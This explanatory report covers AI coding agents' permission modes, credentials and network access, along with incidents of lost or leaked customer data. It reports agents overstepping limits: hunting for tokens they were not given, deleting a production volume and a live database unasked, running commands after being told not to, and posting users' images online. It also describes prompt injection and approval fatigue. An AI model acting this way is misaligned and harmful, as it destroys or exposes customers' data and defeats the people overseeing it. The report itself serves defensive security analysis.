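# Giving AI agents full permissions on customer data, and when to limit this to security teams

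## What full permissions allow an agent to do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running actions through software tools. It can edit a file, query a database or send a request to a website, then use the result to choose its next action, sometimes for hours. Companies use agents to write software, investigate faults and analyse records, and that work often brings them close to customer data. Agent makers also offer settings that let an agent act without a person approving each action first. Whether a company should combine these settings with access to customer data, and which staff may do so, is partly a technical question and partly one of internal control.

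### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. Suppose a developer types "find out why some invoices went out twice". The model cannot open a file itself, so it produces text that includes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the company's code for the word "invoice". Each such request is called a tool call and specifies one action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a database query or a web request.

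An ordinary program around the model receives the tool call, compares it with the permission settings, then runs it, refuses it or waits for a person to approve it. The program adds the search results or the refusal to the model's input, which the model uses to generate its next call. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another call. The invoice question might take five calls or several hundred.

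According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, the program that runs the model enforces the permission rules, not the model itself. An instruction in the prompt such as "stay away from the live database" influences what the model attempts but doesn't change what the program permits. Users and administrators can write rules that deny a tool call, require user approval or allow the call. The program applies them in that order, so a deny rule always overrides the others.

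Approval prompts also protect less data than people may expect. Claude Code can read files in its working folder without approval, even in the mode with the most prompts, and it runs common read-only commands without a prompt in every mode. If the project folder contains a spreadsheet of customers' addresses, the agent can read all of it before any approval prompt appears.

### Four settings that fix what an agent can do

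The permission mode determines which tool calls run immediately, which need approval and which the program refuses. People usually mean this setting when they talk about an agent's permissions, but three other settings matter as much.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens the agent can present to other systems. A database server checks the password and grants the rights the company gave to the account it belongs to. The agent's permission mode doesn't change those rights, so an agent with full permissions still cannot delete a row through a read-only account.

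Network access determines which addresses the agent can fetch material from or send it to. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, its coding agent, the company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

The last setting is the data the agent can open with the access it already has, including the files in its folder, any attached drives and the tables its database account can open. The settings also affect one another. If a file the agent can open contains a password, the agent has gained a credential that nobody meant to give it.

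Bypass mode lets an agent run almost every tool call without approval. An agent has full permissions when it is in bypass mode and also has credentials and network access much broader than its task needs. For example, an agent assigned to delete old test records in bypass mode does not have full permissions if it runs in a container (a walled-off software environment on a computer) with an empty test folder, no passwords and no network. The worst it can do is wreck the container, which a developer can replace in minutes.

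The harm an agent can do in bypass mode, even on the same task, depends on what it can reach. Suppose its container holds the password of the production database (the live one that serves customers) and has a network route to it. If the agent mistakes a live table for a test table, it can delete customers' orders with one command. If it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, it can query those orders and upload them to a stranger. Closing the network route or replacing the password with one for a test database would cut off the agent's access to the orders, even though it would still be in bypass mode.

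### From asking every time to bypass

Permission modes differ because approval prompts interrupt work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that when every file change and command needs approval, users can't start a large task and walk away, and some developers respond by skipping the checks altogether. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's six modes as follows.

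| Mode | What runs without a person's approval | Suggested use |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reads | Sensitive work, or reviewing every action |
| acceptEdits | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing anyway |
| plan | Reads, plus commands that an automated reviewer approves | Exploring code before changing it |
| auto | Everything, subject to an automated reviewer | Long tasks with fewer prompts |
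| dontAsk | Only tools that someone approved in advance | Scripts and automated tests |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's tool calls in place of a person. The names of the modes can be misleading. For example, Anthropic's acceptEdits mode lets the agent run commands that delete files and folders in the working folder without asking for approval, although its name suggests a mode for correcting text.

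OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses the agent can use, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex edits files and runs commands inside its workspace, has no network access, and asks before it goes beyond either limit. A read-only mode restricts it further. Users can also send approval requests to an automated reviewer, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents as an alternative to the earlier choice between frequent human approval and full access. The reviewer sees only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, so commands that stay inside it run without review.

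OpenAI defines full access in Codex as running with no sandbox and no approval prompts. One of its command-line names is "yolo", and OpenAI marks it as not recommended. A user can instead turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, and Codex then does what it can inside the sandbox without asking. Claude Code's dontAsk mode serves a similar purpose by refusing any action that nobody approved beforehand. Because both options let an agent run unattended, the need to leave one alone overnight is not by itself a reason to use bypass mode.

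Codex also once had a stricter policy, under which it asked for approval before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI retired this policy on 20 August 2026, but Vaughan relies on another blogger's account, so the date is uncertain. If he is right, a team that wants a person to review particular commands inside the sandbox must now write rules for those commands.

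### What the makers say bypass is for

Both companies attach warnings to their most permissive mode. Anthropic tells users to run it only in isolated environments such as containers, virtual machines or development containers without internet access, where Claude Code "cannot damage your host system". It adds that the mode offers no protection against unintended actions or prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* advises administrators to "reserve full access for controlled containers". In OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, the on-screen notice for full access warns of a significantly higher risk of "data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

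Anthropic's advice about isolated environments concerns the computer the agent runs on. Customer data is usually stored elsewhere, on a database server or in a cloud service, and a container doesn't protect that data if the password is inside the container. A company could follow the advice and still expose all its customer records by giving the agent a production credential and network access to the database. OpenAI addresses this risk, warning that when Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. It therefore recommends this setup only for trusted code.

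Bypass mode in Claude Code keeps a few checks. Deny rules still block actions, and rules that require a prompt still produce one. The program also intercepts the two standard commands for removing files and folders when they target what Anthropic calls critical paths, such as the user's home directory or the root of the file system. This interception guards against serious accidental deletions on the local machine, but it does not apply to a command that empties a table on a database server, because that command is not a file removal.

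### Defaults that moved during 2026

Knowledge of these products from spring 2026 was out of date by autumn. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an opt-in preview on 24 March and opened it to all users on 10 July. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) gave 14 August as the date it would become the default on Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, sessions on Enterprise plans still started in Manual mode. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, in Claude Code version 2.1.283 or later.

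Two exceptions bear on customer data. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the American law on health information, still start in Manual mode, although their users can switch to auto or bypass. Unattended runs started by a script also begin in Manual mode unless someone has set another mode. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code denies any call in these runs that would need approval, unless someone has arranged for it in advance. Claude Code does not grant full permissions by default. Someone has to turn on bypass mode at launch or in a settings file, and administrators can block it.

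Bypass mode has also changed. Since version 2.1.281, a terminal prompt about deleting a critical path expires after two minutes, and the program then denies the command so that an unattended session can continue. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn off that prompt in bypass mode, which Anthropic advises only in an isolated environment that contains nothing the user needs to keep. Smaller changes arrive almost daily. On 9 November, for instance, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its changelog that tool calls made by "mods", add-ons to Claude Code, would no longer raise a permission prompt, even where the user's rules require one. A configuration that a company approved in August may therefore behave rather differently by December, even if its name is the same.

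### Where customers' data sits

A customer-data repository is any store that holds customers' data or the credentials needed to access it. Examples include databases, data warehouses (large stores of records kept for analysis), and the systems where sales staff keep their contacts. Many code repositories (shared folders where developers keep a program's source code and its history) also qualify.

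Code repositories can contain customer data and database passwords, although the code itself reveals little about customers. A developer investigating a fault might export a few thousand real orders to reproduce it and save the file next to the tests. A log copied into a bug report might contain email addresses. Someone might put the database password in a settings file so that the program can start. Deleting such a file later removes it from the current version, but the repository's history usually keeps the old copy.

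Passwords matter most here because an agent can use them to get from the repository into the database. Many projects keep them in a file named ".env". Anthropic gives this file as an example of one that a deny rule can block the agent's reading tools from opening, but notes that the rule does not stop a script run by the agent from opening it. In auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent read such files by default and send the credentials to the service they belong to. This is sensible when a developer is testing a program, but it also means that giving an agent access to the code can give it access to customers' records, even if nobody entered a database password in the agent's settings.

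### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

In computer security, least privilege is the rule that a person or program should get only the access its task requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, gave the rule its classic formulation. Least privilege limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, because a person or program can't misuse access it was never granted.

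Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does the same thing every time. A payroll program, for example, reads salaries and issues payments, so an administrator only has to list the access it needs once. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, whose developers choose permissions for a fixed purpose that others can check against the code. An agent has no fixed purpose or finished code to inspect, because it works out the steps from a user's request as it goes.

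One example is an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where developers store code and track faults. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have known this before the user typed the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change again. Wiping the agent's memory and working out new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping the memory means deciding on new access while the agent holds text from outsiders, some of which may be hostile. Permissions for the invoice fault are even harder to set, because its cause could lie in the code, in a database table or with an outside payment company, and nobody knows which until the agent has looked.

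The limits of a task are often clear even when the steps are not, so uncertainty about the steps is a weaker reason to grant full permissions at the start than it seems. An agent commenting on issue 745 does not need the customer database, whatever steps it takes. The invoice agent may well need to read some billing records, but it does not need permission to delete them.

Security teams, who look for weaknesses in a company's systems and investigate attacks, have the best case for an exception. An investigator often cannot say beforehand which systems an intruder has reached, so it is also unclear where the agent's access should end. One proposal is therefore that companies reserve full permissions on customer-data repositories for their security teams, while everyone else who uses an agent on such data works with approvals, narrower credentials or a closed network. The proposal applies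 to the combination of bypass mode, broad credentials, an open network and customers' data, so a marketer could still run an agent in bypass mode in an empty container.

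## How broad access leads to lost or exposed customer data

Broad access causes harm only when an agent or a person misuses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, only one of which involves an attacker.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic calls the first cause overeager behaviour. The agent works toward the user's goal but takes steps the user would not have approved, such as using a password it came across or deleting something in its way. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete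 a batch of them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The second cause is an honest mistake about what an action will affect. The agent assumes that a shared resource is a test resource, or that someone else's work is its own. Anthropic doesn't label its log entries by cause, but one entry fits this cause well. A user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague.

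Making agents more obedient would help prevent overeager behaviour but would do much less to prevent mistakes. An agent asked to cancel a job could still cancel the wrong one, even if it never went beyond its instructions.

Prompt injection is the cause that needs an attacker, who puts instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the project's ".env" file, including any passwords in it, to a web address "for validation".

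The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When documenting the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, its early 2026 model, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. OpenAI has since described something close to it. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI at first regarded its test agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, as mainly a security breach. It later concluded that the break-in was part of a broader pattern of models using misaligned strategies to accomplish difficult tasks.

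The two companies seem to mean different things by the word. OpenAI uses it for unacceptable methods on an assigned task, which Anthropic might well class as overeager behaviour. Anthropic tuned its automated reviewer to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had seen both in internal testing. A company that prepares only for attackers would therefore miss the two causes that Anthropic has seen in its own work.

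### PocketOS, step by step

The best-documented loss of customer data happened in April 2026, when an AI agent destroyed production data at PocketOS with no attacker involved. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records, and it kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

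The agent began with a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems. The task didn't require live data, but the agent had network access to Railway, the service that also controlled the production database. Blocking Railway's address would have prevented the later deletion, but it would also have blocked the agent's access to Railway for staging, which used the same address.

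Next, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage on which Railway keeps a database. Nobody had asked for a deletion. A permission mode that required approval for such commands would have let a person review the request first. Crane does not say which permission mode the agent was using, but he says the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. The agent deleted the volume through a web request, which the rule's wording did not strictly cover. Even a broader rule would only have been an instruction, which the model could have failed to follow.

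The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. The search would have failed if the agent had not had access to that file. Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society. He may not have intended to give the agent that access, but Railway's server checked only whether the token was valid.

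Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes, including those in production. This was a fault in the credentials, and a token restricted to staging should have failed when the agent used it on a production volume.

The agent then sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume. Crane says it took nine seconds, which is too little time for a person watching to read the command and intervene. A delay on Railway's side could still have saved the data. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours, during which the customer could undo the deletion. When a program sent the request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer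 that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned.

Railway also stored a volume's regular backups on the volume itself, so the same request deleted them. PocketOS could have kept a copy of the database with another provider, protected by a password that was not on the agent's machine. The agent would still have deleted the live database, but the company could have restored it that afternoon.

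Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the loss or made it brief, and several of them don't involve the agent's settings. The token's permissions also didn't depend on the job of the person running the agent. If a security engineer had started the same agent in the same folder, it could have found the same token.

### Where the accounts of PocketOS conflict

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Reports give different dates, but in his post Crane calls 23 April "the day before our incident", refers to a Friday afternoon, and describes customers arriving at rental desks on the Saturday morning.

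They also disagree on how much data PocketOS lost. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data, in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back online "with all their data". Both parties confirm the recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway.

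Many readers probably saw only the first version. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) still described the three-month gap on 30 April and did not mention the recovery. Customers were harmed despite the recovery, since rental firms spent a Saturday serving people whose bookings they could not see.

Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Other companies may not be able to recover their data this way. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked Railway for the same help. A reply in the thread called the two cases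 very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot to reverse such deletions. An agent that emptied the tables with an ordinary database command might have done more lasting damage.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that customers could restrict project tokens to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

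Both have a stake in the answer, because Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote and Abdelwahab works for Railway. On the facts they give, Crane was wrong to say that no narrower token existed. But none of the three token types Abdelwahab lists was limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so Crane could not have chosen a token that fitted his purpose exactly.

The agent's own explanation is the most quoted evidence in the case and also the weakest. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, which Crane called a confession. A language model produces such an answer from the session text and the question, so the answer may be a plausible story that has little to do with what produced the earlier command. The command itself is firmer evidence. It fits the first two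 causes on Anthropic's list: the agent made an unrequested deletion with a credential meant for something else, and it apparently mistook which environment the volume served.

Railway now holds deletions requested by programs for 48 hours as well. This protects its customers from a repeat of this loss, but the delay would not stop an agent from copying the same customer records to a public website.

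### Three kinds of harm

An agent can delete customers' data, expose it to staff who have no right to see it, or disclose it outside the company. Different safeguards apply to each.

| Harm | What prevents or limits it | What the company can do afterwards |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Deletion | Read-only credentials, delayed deletion, backups stored elsewhere | Restore the data if a copy survives |
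| Exposure inside the company | Access rules for staff, a second person's check before anyone changes them | Close the access and find out who looked |
| Disclosure outside the company | Limits on what the agent can open and where it can send it | Replace passwords and ask others to delete copies |

Safeguards against data loss don't always prevent exposure. A read-only account stops an agent from deleting the orders table but still lets it copy every row. A backup can restore a deleted table but can't undo the exposure once an outsider has read the data.

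#### Deletion at Replit

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent from the AI coding service Replit deleted a live database during a coding experiment, according to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Ticong reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had restored the data.

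The PocketOS agent had to find a stray token before it could do any damage, but Replit's agent could already change the live database, so searching the project for forgotten passwords would not have removed the danger. A freeze that exists only as an instruction to the model also does not technically prevent changes. Lemkin's data would have been safe if the agent had been limited to read-only access during the freeze or had worked on a separate test database.

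Crane mentions a similar failure at Cursor in December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane is an angry customer collecting complaints against a supplier, but he quotes a Cursor team member who admitted a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its planning mode.

#### Exposure inside Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed bad technical advice from an AI agent and made a change that exposed data to colleagues who should not have been able to see it. The agent did not need special access, because the employee made the change using their own access.

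Limiting the agent's credentials or network access would not have helped, and neither would reserving full permissions for security teams, since the agent didn't have full permissions. Meta could have caught the error by requiring a second person to check any change to who can open sensitive data. An alert when a large store of data suddenly became visible to more people could have shortened the exposure. Both are old controls that also work when the bad advice comes from a colleague or a web forum.

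Exposure of customer data to employees is usually easier to contain than disclosure to outsiders. The company can check its logs to see who opened what, and it can order those employees to delete any copies. It may still have broken the law or its promises to customers.

#### Disclosure at Vercel

The theft at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, began with an AI office product that Vercel had not bought. The product, which Context.ai released in June 2025, had agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

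Such a grant creates an OAuth token, which lets one online service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. An attacker stole the token from Context.ai. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the break-in to an infection with ordinary password-stealing malware in about February 2026. Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems in March, blocked the access and shut those systems down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

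Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the attack in a security bulletin. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then read customers' environment variables, which are application settings that often hold database passwords and access keys. Vercel had stored some of these in a form that its systems could turn back into readable text, and customers had not marked them as sensitive. Vercel first notified what it called a limited subset of customers, and later found a few more compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October.

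The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. The asking price is poor evidence of how much the attacker took, because it reflects what the seller hopes to get.

Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant "Allow All" access to its Google Workspace. Vercel's bulletin does not mention this grant and describes a highly sophisticated attacker. Both accounts can be true, but the grant is the part other companies can most easily prevent. Their administrators can require approval before an employee connects an outside service to a work account.

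The attacker used access that the employee had set up for agents. No agent took a dangerous action, so none of Anthropic's four causes covers this case. Standing access creates this risk because it stays valid between tasks. A stolen token with such access works even if the agent it was meant for is idle or the employee has forgotten the product. A company that monitors only its agents' actions would have seen nothing wrong.

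Some of this harm was reversible, because customers can replace a leaked password. Vercel urged customers to do so and warned that deleting their projects or accounts was not enough, since the leaked passwords might still open other systems. Customers cannot similarly replace their names, addresses or photographs.

#### The images from ChatGPT

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. OpenAI confirmed the main point in a statement quoted by PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), saying it had found 53 instances "to date" in which user-provided images went to image-hosting sites. The company added, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

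According to OpenAI, the agents posted the images as unlisted links, so a stranger would have needed the link to find one. OpenAI says it removed most of the images with the hosting companies' help and was still working on the rest. It also says the agents were running in its research environment, not carrying out tasks for customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, adds that the leaks happened before the safeguards OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in.

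The coverage describes users' consent differently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* describes users who had authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, while Mills describes users who had not opted out. Her wording is more informative because users who never looked at the setting could have been included. OpenAI excludes data from business accounts unless an administrator has opted in.

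OpenAI had also removed account details and run a filter to remove names and contact information. This reduced the risk to users, but OpenAI said it meant the company could not match the images to accounts and so could not tell the people affected. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed identifiable people, so outside readers can't judge how serious the disclosure was.

The incident is evidence that agents can send out user data without an outside attacker, even at a company that builds agents. It is weaker evidence about ordinary companies, whose agents do different work under different controls. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the AI research group Transluce, told Mills it was "certainly plausible" that an agent working for a business could reveal sensitive information while following an instruction. The relevant safeguards for both kinds of company are limits on which data the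 agent can open and which outside sites it can send data to. Backups and delayed deletion do not prevent this kind of exposure.

### How far case reports can be trusted

Case reports like these show how a loss can happen and which safeguard was missing. Estimating how often agents cause losses would also require a count of the tasks that end without trouble, and nobody keeps one.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The failure rate would be nearly 2 percent if those cases came from ten thousand agent tasks, but about one in 530,000 if they came from a hundred million. The same number of cases would therefore support opposite decisions about whether to give an agent access to customers' records, depending on how many tasks the agents performed.

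Cyera also sells data-security software, including a product named Agent Guardian. It therefore gains from a long list of cases and has little reason to look for evidence that the danger is small, though that is no reason to think it invented any of them. Railway has a similar interest when it recommends its own agent and connection service as safer than the route the PocketOS agent took. Companies that have suffered a loss have an incentive to keep it quiet, so any public list probably leaves out many cases.

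To test its automated reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set is useful for measuring how many such actions a reviewer catches, but a company can't use it to estimate how many to expect in a month, because Anthropic chose only sessions that contained one.

Errors can also remain in incident collections long after the facts are known, and they carry over into any totals calculated from the entries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes PocketOS in its monitor of AI incidents, under the title *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The entry, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, reports "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. It also reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's 30 hours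 was how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. It lists the industry as real estate, apparently because PocketOS serves "rental" businesses.

Some reported deletions may never have happened. In May 2026, a Railway customer wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had erased a production database. Railway sent an automated reply that the customer's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", meaning the system never applied it. The reply may be wrong, but someone collecting incident reports who saved only the first post would have recorded a lost database.

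Better records would settle many of these disputes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what information developers and companies using agents should keep for investigators. In the PocketOS case, Crane published the deletion command and the agent's later explanation, but not the permission mode or the full sequence of tool calls. Without the missing details, an outsider can't tell whether someone had turned off approval prompts, whether a person approved the command without reading it, or whether a safeguard in Cursor failed.

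## Approval prompts, automated reviewers and the case for running without prompts

If someone at PocketOS approved the deletion without reading the prompt, the prompt protected the database no better than bypass mode would have. That possibility is central to the case for letting agents run unattended, whose supporters argue that prompts prevent little harm and that long tasks finish sooner without them.

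### What waiting costs

An agent that stops to ask for approval does nothing until someone answers. Suppose a developer starts a long task in the evening and goes home. If the agent asks five minutes later whether it may download a software package, the developer returns the next morning to five minutes of work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agents work on research problems overnight and have code ready for review by morning.

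Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how automated review reduces interruptions with 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode, but an automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person three times instead of 720. The ratio depends on the work and on how tightly a company restricts the sandbox.

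Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review). This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because auto mode was still optional on those plans when Anthropic published the figure, so users chose whether to turn it on. Developers with long, well-defined tasks have the most to gain from auto mode, and they might have produced more code in any mode. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or value. To measure auto mode's effect, Anthropic would have to assign developers to the two modes at random.

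### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that happens when a person has to approve many similar requests. The problem is older than AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, cites research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents before starting work. It infers that many users click through prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision from approving a command,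 since a user may prefer another approach.

Even an attentive person may not learn enough from a prompt to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do to the files. If the command runs a script, the user would have to open and understand the script to know what they were approving.

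Many users respond by turning prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in isolated containers, where it recommends the mode, so the figure doesn't show what share of users are taking a serious risk. But 62% of users have at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

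Others keep the prompts on but write rules that remove most of them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which permits almost everything, since an interpreter can run whatever program the agent writes. OpenAI found a sizeable minority of its own staff doing the same with Codex.

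The habit seems to grow with experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes another Anthropic study, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. This can be sensible while someone is at the screen, but nobody is there to interrupt an unattended run.

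Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 68% were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking personal data. Among the 147 who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported neither. Developers in safety-critical work also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. A survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, and heavy users may encounter both more incidents and more prompts. Still, these answers give little support for relying on training staff to read prompts carefully.

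### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic used a research vendor to test whether people read permission prompts. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the study recorded how the tester responded. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

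The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, so in this experiment approval prompts added almost nothing to the automated check.

The testers' rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed flat. That fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue can't explain all the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

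These rates may not apply directly to a company's own staff. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no customers' records to lose. An engineer responsible for a live database might well read more carefully than someone paid to complete a coding session. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the reviewer to catch than the ambiguous actions that occur in ordinary work. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall. Anthropic also paid for the experiment and published it to justify a change to its product.

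In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also points out that the reviewer would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

An independent experiment suggests people can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

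The two results probably differ because of the tasks. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "read recent bank transactions" and saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which were for unwanted actions. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a long run of good ones. Coding agents produce prompts more like those in Anthropic's experiment, but Yan's result suggests that fewer and clearer requests could make human approval more useful. Yan's participants still let through about two in five unwanted actions.

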